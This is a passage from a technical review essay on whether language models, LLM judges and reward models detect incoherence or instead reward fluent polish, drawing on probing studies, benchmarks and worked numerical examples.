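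The results from the six models are only weak evidence that losing the signal leads models to judge coherence poorly. De Langis and colleagues cite Llama 3.1 70B in support, since it had the largest gap in ratings and one of the two most accurate probes at the end of the story. But Qwen2.5 72B had an equally accurate probe there and a rating gap of only 0.68, while Qwen3 8B had one of the least accurate probes and a gap of 1.17. And if the signal was never about coherence, keeping it until the end would not make the ratings accurate, because a model that relied on it would mark down surprising stories along with incoherent ones.

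Other evidence shows that even a small model has some machinery for relating sentences. *Discursive Circuits* (2025) traced how GPT-2 medium chooses a continuation that fits a connective, such as a cause after "because". For most kinds of relation, about 0.2% of the model's connections were enough to reproduce around 90% of its behaviour. Connections found with one scheme for classifying relations also worked well with two others, so they probably don't just reflect one set of labels. In these tests, though, a connective marks how the two pieces of text are related. The model has to connect Mary's order to a sentence about her diet several paragraphs earlier without such a cue.

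### Rain in the desert

The stories contain two kinds of conflict. In 10, an event clashes with the setting, as when a family on holiday in the desert gets caught in a rainstorm. In the other 15, a character acts against an established trait, as when Kim, who pets every dog she sees, runs from one in fear. De Langis and colleagues found that probes did better on the setting conflicts, which also raised perplexity more. They suggest that models rely on general knowledge of places like deserts, and do less well when only the story supplies the relevant fact.

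The perplexity result is weaker than it looks, because perplexity is an exponential and the same increase in surprisal adds more to a perplexity that is already high. In Llama 3.1 70B, on the 18 original stories, average perplexity rose from 6.3 to 11.7 for character conflicts and from 16.0 to 31.3 for setting conflicts. The increase for setting conflicts is almost three times as large, but both figures nearly doubled. Setting conflicts caused the larger proportional increase in four of the six models, and character conflicts did in the other two. The difference between the probes doesn't have this problem, although it is based on very few stories.

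The comparison with people is also incomplete. People took about 1,970 milliseconds to read the critical sentences in the setting stories and 1,910 in the character stories, a difference that was not statistically significant. These times don't measure how much a contradiction slowed people down. The human experiment was not designed to compare the two kinds of conflict, and de Langis and colleagues judged that it had too little data to do so. People may therefore share the models' greater sensitivity to settings.

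A fantasy story would test the explanation more directly. If the story establishes that rain never falls in a certain forest, a later scene with rain there would still fit general knowledge, so a model could detect the contradiction only by using the story's own rule.

### Longer stories and stronger models

Similar tests of stronger models have examined only their answers. Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted contradictions in short stories, mostly fairy tales, myths and legends. They picked a fact from a story's opening, had a language model rewrite the whole story as if that fact were false, and joined the original opening to the rest of the rewritten version. Human readers then checked that the result contradicted itself. The final test had 207 flawed stories and 207 original ones, averaging 731 words.

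Claude 3.5 Sonnet distinguished the flawed stories from the originals with 76% accuracy, the same as a group of undergraduates studying English. Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 57%. The flawed stories contain text written by a model and the originals don't, so a difference in style could have helped the models tell them apart. Ahuja and colleagues guarded against this with a second task, in which a model also had to point to the conflicting sentences. On that task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.67 and the students scored 0.68.

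The students mostly made mistakes by overlooking details. The models more often reported contradictions that weren't there, for example by treating a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale as a mistake. More reasoning helped little. OpenAI's o1 scored 71% at its lowest reasoning setting and 69% at its highest. In stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model, again o1, scored only 61%. The models in this test and the six that rated the stories about Mary and others all date from 2025 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence of what current frontier models can do.

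Finding a planted contradiction is easier than listing every contradiction in a novel. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, report that when a judge reads a whole story, the number of contradictions it lists per 10,000 words falls by roughly 40% as the story grows from 20,000 to 50,000 words, and by roughly 40% again from 50,000 to 100,000. The story becomes five times as long, but the judge lists only about 1.8 times as many contradictions. They attribute this to the judge's limited ability to list errors in very long texts. To compare stories of different lengths, they have the judge report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, using all the earlier text as evidence.

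Models also contradict themselves in the stories they write. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, collected stories from a range of models and had o4-mini search them for contradictions. Most of the contradictions concerned facts and timelines, and they tended to appear near the middle of a story. In two Qwen3 models, contradictory passages also had higher token entropy, meaning that the model spread its probabilities over more possible next words. High entropy might therefore help to locate contradictions in fluent prose, but it can't identify them on its own, because a writer also has many options at an ordinary turn in the plot.

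Li, Guo and colleagues recorded 0.11 errors per 10,000 words for GPT-5. Wan and Chen, who adapted the same benchmark, recorded 5.4 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a later OpenAI model, when it wrote each story in one go. This almost 50-fold difference more likely comes from the procedure for finding errors than from the later model being worse. A low count may therefore mean that a story is consistent or that the judge missed its contradictions.

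## Whether judges and reward models score sense or polish

Even if a language model's hidden states carry information about coherence, the scores it gives to texts may depend on something else. Developers score text with two kinds of model, judges and reward models. A judge writes its verdict in answer to a prompt. In a typical prompt, from *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), the judge is given four criteria (fluency, coherence, consistency and readability) and has to choose which of two passages is better overall. The prompt doesn't specify how to weight the criteria, so the judge has to decide.

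Asking for separate scores doesn't always keep the criteria apart. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses one prompt for fluency and another for relevance. But the fluency prompt asks whether a text is grammatical, natural and coherent, so a low fluency score could mean bad grammar or incoherence.

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $r(x, y)$, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers often train it on pairs of responses in which somebody preferred one to the other. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between the two scores into the probability of that preference, and training minimises the loss

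$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{+}) - r(x, y_{-})\big)$$

where $y_{+}$ is the preferred response, $y_{-}$ is the other and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the predicted probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13.

The loss depends only on the difference, whatever produced it. Suppose a reward model computes $r = ac + bf$, where $c$ is a response's coherence and $f$ is its polish, and suppose the preferred response in every training pair is one unit better at both. The difference is then $a + b$, so three very different reward models have the same loss:

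| Weight on coherence, $a$ | Weight on polish, $b$ | Difference in training pairs | Clumsy sense minus fluent nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The last column compares a clumsy sentence that makes sense, like the one about the kettle, with a fluent one that doesn't, like the one about the staircase. A reward model can learn to score sense above polish only from such pairs.

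Real preference data are more mixed, but surface features still predict many of the labels. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, examined five public datasets and found that simple predictors using only surface form reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels. In RewardBench, a common test for reward models, the shorter response was correct in 59.7% of pairs. A judge or reward model can therefore agree with such labels fairly often without evaluating what the texts mean.

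### Three ways to overrate nonsense

Polished nonsense can get a high score because of any of three failures:

- The model doesn't detect the incoherence. Its coherence score stays the same when a text stops making sense, and it can't point to the fault.
- The model detects the incoherence but gives it little weight. Its coherence score falls, while its overall score hardly changes.
- The model applies the wrong criterion. Its coherence score responds to something else, such as grammar.

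An overall score can't distinguish these failures. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to damage one property of a text at a time, ask the model for separate scores, and ask it to find the fault. The story ratings probably include one case where the model gave coherence little weight when rating quality, since contradictions lowered Llama 3.1 70B's coherence ratings much more than its quality ratings.

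### When spelling mistakes lower a coherence score

In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (NLG stands for natural language generation), Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 damage each of 1,000 short texts, such as summaries and paraphrases, in 18 ways, each targeting one criterion. Forty annotators checked a sample and judged which criteria each kind of damage should affect. GPT-3.5 then scored the original and damaged texts on 11 criteria. The table shows how many points some of the scores fell.

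| Damage | Fluency | Coherence | Grammaticality | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong connectives, such as a misplaced "therefore" | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Wrong verb forms | 2.43 | 0.98 | 2.97 | 1.30 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 3.65 | 1.70 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.78 | 3.09 |

The coherence and grammaticality scores were clearly affected by errors they were not meant to measure. Spelling mistakes lowered the coherence score almost eight times as much as putting the sentences in the wrong order did. Conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, although a sentence with a wrong fact can be grammatical.

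The tiny effects in the first two rows are harder to interpret. GPT-3.5 may have missed the damage or given it little weight, and some of the damage was trivial. A three-sentence summary is easy to follow in reverse order, while a conflicting fact can invert its message. The annotators judged which scores should fall, but not by how much.

The confusion was also hard to remove. It persisted when Hu, Gao and colleagues left the criterion blank, which suggests that GPT-3.5 applied a default standard of quality regardless of the criterion. Telling the model to use only the given criterion helped slightly and unreliably. GPT-4 detected the intended damage better, but grammatical errors and conflicting facts affected its scores on unrelated criteria even more than they affected GPT-3.5's. Better detection therefore doesn't guarantee that a model applies the right criterion.

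In measurement theory, a test has discriminant validity if it doesn't measure things it is supposed to exclude. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, argue that judges often lack it. They report no new experiments, but they point out that a correlation between judges' scores and human ratings, the usual defence of judges, doesn't show which property the two have in common. Researchers also define the properties inconsistently. Of three papers that tested judges on the fluency ratings in SummEval, a collection of rated news summaries, one used the original definition, one wrote its own and one gave none.

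The same objection applies to more recent evidence of agreement. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies and found that judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts. They also listed overvaluing fluent but weak reasoning among the known biases. Judges with this bias can still agree with experts because most fluent answers in ordinary data also make sense.

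Coherence still seems to be one of the harder criteria for current judges. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) measured how faithfully seven judges followed the meaning of a rubric. On SummEval, six did worst on coherence or relevance and best on consistency (agreement with the source article). The seventh, GPT-5.4, did worst on consistency. A judge can check consistency against the source but has no comparable reference for coherence.

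People also let one quality influence their scores for another, which psychologists call the halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared 12 LLM judges with trained human raters of student essays. It measured halo as the correlation between scores on different traits after accounting for each essay's general quality. The LLM judges averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49, while human raters ranged from close to zero to about 0.26. The study found no credible evidence that LLM judges are worse than trained people, but left the question unresolved.

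Some judges confuse criteria more crudely, by scoring only one part of a rubric. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 judges graded essays from the Thai bar exam with a rubric that covered both the final answer and the legal reasoning. One small model gave high marks to any essay with the right final answer, however bad the reasoning. Another put every essay that lacked the decisive citation in the same band, whether or not its answer was right. A judge asked to score writing quality might similarly score only the grammar.

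### How much coherence counts

When a judge scores each criterion and also gives an overall verdict, a regression can estimate how much each criterion counts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a method whose simplest version is

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $o_i$ is the overall verdict on text $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the text's score on criterion $j$ and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the scores leave unexplained. If the coefficient for coherence is close to zero, the judge gives coherence little weight. The criterion scores explained 74% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10% in those of DeepSeek-R1-32B. The remainder could come from criteria that nobody asked for or from random variation.

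This method works badly if a judge doesn't score its criteria independently. When the coherence and fluency scores rise and fall together, the regression can't separate their effects on the verdict. It may then explain nearly all the variation in verdicts while leaving the weight of each score uncertain.

### Current models and fluent nonsense

The theologian Christoph Heilig tested OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 with pseudo-literary nonsense, as described in The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026). He began with three plain sentences about a man who sees a surveillance camera in the rain. Later versions added more and more words from film noir, technical jargon and other sources, ending with near-gibberish such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". The models consistently rated the nonsense higher than the plain text, even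 when they reasoned first.

The comparison with the plain text matters because a high rating alone may only mean that the judge is lenient. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that changing the judge model shifted leniency by up to 56 percentage points in a task on answer accuracy. Heilig compared texts rated by the same model, so leniency can't explain the result.

Heilig asked for literary quality, which isn't the same as coherence. Many admired poems are hard to make sense of, and a judge could notice that a text is senseless and still reward its imagery. A better test of detection would ask the same models for a coherence score and a paraphrase of each sentence. The philosopher Henry Shevlin, who wasn't involved in the work, doubted that people are very different from the models. Heilig also found that adding nonsense to an argument could raise or lower GPT's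 rating of it. This is more worrying, because style should matter less in an argument.

*Death of the Novel(ty)* (Saakyan, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested detection more directly. Twenty-six professional writers read short passages of fiction by people and by models, and marked expressions that were original or that didn't make sense in context. One expression they marked was GPT-5's "a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Five frontier models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then had to find the marked expressions.

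All five models were much better at finding original expressions than at finding ones that didn't make sense. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of marked expressions a model finds with the share of its choices that are right, were above 40 out of 100 for originality and below 20 for sense. GPT-5, given a few examples, scored 41.3 and 13.5, while random choices scored 9.6 and 2.3. No model could realistically score 100 on either, because it would have to predict every writer's opinion. But the writers agreed with one another about equally on both questions, so their disagreements explain little of the gap.

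This is the best evidence here for a failure of detection, because the models had to locate the fault, not just decide how much it mattered. But the test also partly measures fluency, because the writers' instructions covered phrases that sounded awkward in context.

Chen and colleagues used claims that go beyond their evidence to test whether judges notice small changes in meaning. Changing "may improve" to "improves", for example, makes a claim stronger without making it less fluent. Human annotators confirmed which edits changed the meaning. Across seven judges, verdicts changed after only 32% of the edits that should have changed them, compared with about 5% of edits to format, register or word order. Removing a hedge changed 21% of verdicts, and extending a claim to a new field changed 45%.

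Changes in meaning affected these judges more than changes in wording did, so they were not responding only to style. They still missed most changes in meaning, or gave them too little weight. Chen and colleagues used a cut-off to convert the judges' graded scores into verdicts, so a judge could have lowered its score a little without changing its verdict.

### Questions that make no sense

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench v2, described by the model-comparison site Arena, tests models with 100 questions that use real technical terms but have meaningless premises. The questions cover software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three judge models grade each answer green if it clearly rejects the question, amber if it mentions a problem but goes along with the premise anyway, and red if it treats the question as valid. The table shows the share of green answers for some of the models, using the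 best result Arena gives for each.

| Model | Clear rejections |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (multi-agent) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% |

Larger models generally did better, but Qwen 3.5 far outperformed the larger DeepSeek V3.2. More reasoning did not reliably help, and it worsened results in several model families. Arena suggests that training on reasoning teaches models to solve whatever problem they get, and that training aimed at this weakness can probably correct it.

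An amber answer shows that a model detected the problem but gave it too little weight. A red answer is ambiguous, because a model may detect that a question is meaningless and still answer it as if it made sense, to be helpful. The benchmark also tests how models answer questions, which can differ from how they grade texts. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected only 37% of the questions, yet it was one of the three judges, which agreed on the grade about 80% of the time.

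### Clumsy answers and plain ones

If judges scored only polish, clumsy answers that make sense should do badly. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested this on a system that grades short answers about how to handle situations at work or in a group. The system has GPT-5 models extract features such as evidence of collaboration, then combines them with a regression trained on human ratings. Walsh and Ivan took 545 answers and randomly changed, deleted or inserted characters:

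| Characters altered | Mean score (1–5) |
|---|---|
| None | 3.11 |
| 10% | 3.21 |
| 20% | 3.08 |
| 30% | 2.98 |
| 40% | 2.24 |
| 50% | 1.70 |

Scores hardly changed until about 30% of the characters were wrong, by which point people can barely read the text. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but left the mean score at 3.12, while repeating the whole answer lowered it to 2.82. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the mean slightly, to 3.28. The system penalised off-topic answers heavily, so its scores did depend on the input.

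Walsh and Ivan work for the company that built the system, and it is more than a judge with a prompt. Still, it shows that polish can have little effect on the scores of a system based on language models if its designers specify what it should score. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading for legal answers, similarly concludes that a task-specific rubric does the most to bring automatic grades closer to human ones. More detail doesn't help by itself, since GPT-3.5 scored texts in much the same way whether Hu, Gao and colleagues gave it only a criterion's name or a description of every score from 1 to 5. But those descriptions defined general qualities such as fluency and were not written for a particular task.

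*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), by contrast, warns that small differences in wording or punctuation can change a model's score for a student's short answer. It describes children's writing as a particular risk, because their phonetic spellings are easy for a person to understand but unfamiliar to a model.

For reward models, the closest test is RM-Bench, which pairs better answers with worse ones at different levels of style. *BiasReducer* (2026) explains that the hard setting uses only the combinations in which the better answer has the plainer style. A reward model that went by style alone would get every pair in this setting wrong. The benchmark's answers cover chat, maths, code and safety, according to *RightDiff* (2026), and the worse ones can be mistaken or unsafe without being incoherent. The usual accuracy figure also averages over the easy and hard combinations, so a reward model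 with a strong preference for style can still get a respectable average.

Other results suggest that style has a limited effect on reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) paraphrased pairs of responses and found that reward models' preferences largely survived, which suggests they didn't depend on particular phrases. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models favor the familiar style of particular language models. On average, this preference accounted for about 1% of the variation in how reward models ranked responses, though for individual models it was 4% to 16%. Familiarity is only one aspect of polish, and neither study tested polish against coherence.

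### Solutions without their questions

Some reward models learn from labels for correctness instead of preferences. If $z$ is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for an incorrect one, and $r$ is the predicted probability that it is correct, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[z \log r + (1 - z) \log (1 - r)\big]$$

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied what affects the scores reward models give to solutions to maths problems. They removed the question, replaced it with another, changed its numbers or cut some of the steps in the solution, then measured how much the score changed.

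Removing the question generally changed the scores least. Changing its numbers had a large effect, especially on simple word problems, and leaving only the final answer usually had the largest. Changing the numbers leaves the style of both question and solution intact, so these reward models can't be scoring style alone and must also respond to whether the numbers match.

Xu and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of several solutions. The table shows the average percentage of problems solved across four maths benchmarks. Skywork chose from 16 solutions by a Qwen model, and the two Llama reward models chose from eight solutions by a much weaker Llama model. An outcome model learns from whether the final answer is correct, and a process model learns from whether each step is correct.

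| Input to the reward model | Skywork 1.5B | Llama, outcome | Llama, process |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No selection) | 64.4 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| Question and whole solution | 66.5 | 35.2 | 33.0 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 | 31.1 |
| Question and second half of solution | 65.5 | 32.2 | 30.8 |
| Question and first half of solution | 64.6 | 32.6 | 29.7 |
| Wrong question and whole solution | 65.4 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

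Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 81% of the improvement from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models assess whether a solution is consistent, not whether it follows from the question. But a solution can be internally consistent and still be wrong. Suppose a question asks how many 250-millilitre cups a 2-litre kettle can fill. A solution that starts with a 1.5-litre kettle and arrives at six cups has no internal flaw, and nobody could tell it was wrong without seeing the question.

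When given the wrong question, both Llama reward models did slightly worse than no selection at all, so their scores clearly depended on how the question and solution fit together. The evidence therefore doesn't show that reward models ignore the question when they have it. Their success without the question is less surprising given that solutions often repeat its numbers, and many wrong solutions contain an arithmetic slip that is visible on its own.

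The experiment does not show how these models would score a polished solution whose steps contradict one another. Cutting half the steps breaks the argument but also makes the text look unfinished. Reordering the steps or reversing one inference, while keeping the length and style the same, would test coherence more directly.

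## Reading a judge's assessment from its hidden states

When a judge gives polished nonsense a high score, its hidden states may or may not contain information about the fault. If they do, a developer could ignore the written score and read a better one from the hidden states. The stories about Mary and others suggest that this is possible, since probes distinguished coherent stories from contradictory ones better than the models' own ratings did. Other researchers have tried the same approach on judges and reward models, but mostly to recover overall quality rather than coherence.

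### Finer scores from the same judge

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) began by showing that judges' written ratings are inconsistent and bunch near the top of the scale. They had 12 judges rate each response ten times, with some randomness in their output. Even the steadiest judges gave their most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least steady 40% to 50%. On a five-point scale, Llama 3 70B rated the response that GPT-4 preferred above its rival in 50.1% of pairs, and gave both the same rating in another 42.5%.

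Girrbach and colleagues compared written ratings with three alternatives. The first is the average of all possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each:

$$S = \sum_{n} n \, p(n)$$

Suppose a judge gives one response a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and gives another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 7. The most likely written rating is 8 for both, but the probability-weighted averages are 8.4 and 7.6. This average is one alternative to the written rating. A second is the probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked whether a response is good. Both use only the model's output probabilities, while a third alternative applies a linear probe to the hidden state just before the judge writes its rating.

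The table shows how often each score favoured the better response, averaged over ten benchmarks of paired responses. The probes in the table were trained on pairs that GPT-4 helped label.

| Judge | Written rating (1–10) | Weighted rating | Probability of "yes" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Prometheus 7B | 0.66 | failed | failed | 0.73 |
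| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 | not tested |
| Selene-1 70B | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | not tested |

The probe helped most where the output probabilities were misleading. Weighting Qwen3 14B's ratings by their probabilities made them worse, but a probe on the same model did better than its written ratings. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, couldn't follow either of the two new prompts, but a probe on its hidden states was still useful. On Phi-4, whose probabilities were more reliable, the probe did no better than the weighted rating.

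Some of these gains come from breaking ties. Girrbach and colleagues broke ties between written ratings at random, so a judge that ranked 40% of pairs correctly, 10% wrongly and tied the rest would score 65%. A finer score can improve on that by ordering the tied pairs better than chance, without contradicting any of the written ratings.

The probes did less well at rating single responses. Phi-4's written ratings had an average correlation of 0.59 with reference ratings from people or GPT-4, compared with 0.46 for its probe scores. Training may have pushed the probe's scores towards the ends of the scale, which would weaken their correlation with five-point ratings even if the order were right. At ranking answers from 22 models to the same prompt, the probe did slightly better, with a rank correlation of 0.43 compared with 0.38. The reference rankings came from GPT-5 mini, so this test measures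 agreement with another model.

### When the better-looking answer is worse

A benchmark that judges usually get wrong is a better test of whether their hidden states still contain the right assessment. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, used the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the response that looks better on the surface is the one people labelled worse. They had 50 open judges compare each pair in both orders and averaged the results to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, slightly below chance. A linear probe on the same judges' hidden states, trained on some of the pairs and tested on the rest, agreed with the labels 84.6% of the time.

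These averages put a lower limit on how often the probe was right after a wrong verdict. The verdicts were wrong on 54.4% of pairs and the probe on 15.4%, so even if every one of the probe's errors fell on a pair that the verdict also got wrong,

$$P(\text{verdict wrong, probe right}) \ge 0.544 - 0.154 = 0.390$$

The probe therefore recovered the preferred response after at least 72% of the wrong verdicts (0.390 / 0.544). Guessing would recover about half.

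But the probe may have used a shortcut. In this benchmark, always choosing the shorter response gives an accuracy of 79.9%, and a probe trained on the benchmark's labels can easily learn that rule. Mukherjee and Sitaram checked for this in two ways:

- They measured nine surface features, including length, position, headings, lists and bold type, and used regression to subtract whatever these features could predict from the probe's inputs. A new probe trained on the remainder reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when they shuffled the labels. It beat the shuffled version in all 50 judges.
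- They balanced the pairs for length. On those pairs, a simpler version of the probe reached 68.4% and the verdicts 48.2%.

About half of the probe's advantage over guessing disappeared when the surface features were removed. The other half is good evidence that the hidden states contain information about the preferred response that isn't in the verdict. It isn't evidence that the judge used this information to reach its verdict, and Mukherjee and Sitaram don't claim that it did.

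### Predicting when a probe will help

Mukherjee and Sitaram repeated the comparison on seven other benchmarks and looked for a way to predict where a probe would be worth training. Their measure is the accuracy of a classifier given only the lengths of the two responses. They expect reading the hidden states to help when length alone predicts the human labels well. The table gives average accuracies for the 50 judges.

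| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.647 |
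| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The rank correlation between the first column and the probe's gain over a verdict from one order is 0.90. As a rule of thumb, Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest training a probe when length alone reaches about 0.75. Below that, averaging the verdicts from both orders gives most of the benefit without labels.

The rule is useful for choosing an evaluation method, but it is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems. The gains in the table include whatever the probe learned from length, and a probe can learn more from length on benchmarks where length predicts the labels. On RewardBench 2, the classifier given only the lengths beat the probe. The two columns would therefore be somewhat related even if the hidden states contained nothing useful besides length.

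The probes also depended heavily on their training data. One trained on LLMBar scored 29 points lower on RewardBench 2 than the judges' verdicts did, and probes trained on all but one benchmark beat the verdicts on the remaining one in only one of eight cases. A general representation of quality should transfer better. A developer who has labels for the right kind of text may do better to use them to train the judge itself. In a comparison of four judges on three benchmarks with 256 labels, a probe raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 63.4%, while fine-tuning a small set of added weights raised it to 72.4%.

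On JudgeBench, Girrbach and colleagues report an accuracy of about 0.9 for their probe on Qwen3 14B, compared with 0.61 for the model's written ratings. Mukherjee and Sitaram's panel included the same model, and their probes averaged 0.548. The procedures differ, since Girrbach and colleagues had the judge read one response at a time and trained their probes on other data. But a gap this large needs an explanation, and until there is one, the higher figure is weak evidence that the judges' hidden states contained the right answers.

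A developer who wants to grade essays or stories usually scores one text at a time rather than comparing two. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this kind of scoring on two sets of responses in Indian languages that people had scored against a rubric, and the probe did no better than the judge's written scores. They had predicted this, because a single response offers no difference in length or position to mislead the judge. But on both sets, the written scores and the probe each had close to zero correlation with the human scores, so the test can't distinguish a judge whose written scores already reflect its internal assessment from one whose hidden states were also uninformative.

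### A direction for the rating itself

These probes learn from the opinions of people or other models about which response is better. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the direction that determines the judge's own rating, to explain why a judge's assessment can change with the format in which it answers. For example, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

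They found the direction by swapping part of the model's internal state between two texts. They took pairs of texts with opposite human labels, such as a pair of sentences with similar meanings and a pair with different ones, and recorded the activity $h$ of one attention head just before the rating. A rotation $R$ gives the same activity in new coordinates:

$$r = Rh$$

They then replaced the first coordinate of $r$ for one text with its value for the other, rotated the result back and ran the rest of the model. They trained $R$ until this swap made the model give the other text's rating.

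Suppose $h$ has only two entries and the rating depends on their sum. A text with a high rating has $h = (4, 2)$, with a sum of 6 and a difference of 2. A text with a low rating has $h = (1, 3)$, with a sum of 4 and a difference of −2. Giving the second text the first text's sum while keeping its own difference produces $(2, 4)$, and the model gives it the high rating. Giving it the first text's difference while keeping its own sum produces $(3, 1)$, and the rating stays low. Training has to find the coordinate to swap, which in this example is the sum.

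Once $R$ is fixed, the first coordinate of a new text serves as its score. Feldhus and colleagues compared how closely this score and three others ranked texts in the order given by human labels. The table shows the average rank correlations for five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters.

| Dataset | What the judge rates | Written rating | Weighted rating | Trained probe | Swapped direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
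| STS-B | similarity of two sentences | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Yelp | how positive a review is | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| RewardBench | helpfulness of a response | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

One number from one attention head comes impressively close to a probe with thousands of inputs, but it offers little as a practical judge. On RewardBench it beat the written rating in four of the five models, but only by 0.003 to 0.022, which could easily be chance with about 200 responses. The weighted rating, which needs no access to hidden states, did at least as well on average in all three datasets. The direction also depended indirectly on human labels, because Feldhus and colleagues used them to choose pairs with opposite labels. They describe it as needing no human labels because the model's own rating was the target in training.

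The choice of target also limits what the direction can correct. If a judge rates fluent nonsense highly, training finds the coordinate that produces that rating, so the nonsense will score highly on it too. This method can recover an assessment that gets lost between formats, but not one that the judge never makes. The probes trained on outside labels don't have this restriction.

### Coherence in reward models

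Of these studies, only *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures coherence separately from overall quality. Huo and colleagues froze a range of reward models and trained linear classifiers to predict six qualities from the hidden state at the end of each response. The harmlessness labels came from a safety dataset, and the labels for the other five qualities came from responses that people had rated from 0 to 4 on each quality. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications for some of the models in the simpler version of the test, which has two classes per quality. The last row is a chat model that serves as a baseline.

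| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 87.5 | 74.7 | 75.6 | 72.6 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 82.2 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 |

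An accuracy above 70% for coherence may show little, because most of the responses were labeled coherent, including 68% of those in the training data. Huo and colleagues don't report the share in the test data, but it was probably about 72.6%. Many reward models, from two to 13 billion parameters, scored between 72.5% and 72.7%, and several also scored 72.6% in a harder version with three classes, where the "coherent" class covers the same responses. A classifier that always answered "coherent" would get the same score in both versions, so these classifiers probably learned only to do that. The repeated scores of 90.9% for complexity and 82.2% for verbosity suggest the same problem.

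The 90.9% coherence score listed for one reward model, UltraRM-13B, is far higher than the others and almost certainly a mistake in the table. Its row contains the same numbers as RM-Gemma-2B's to within 0.1, but with four of them shifted one column to the left and the helpfulness score moved to the end. In the harder version, UltraRM-13B scored 72.6% for coherence, similar to the others.

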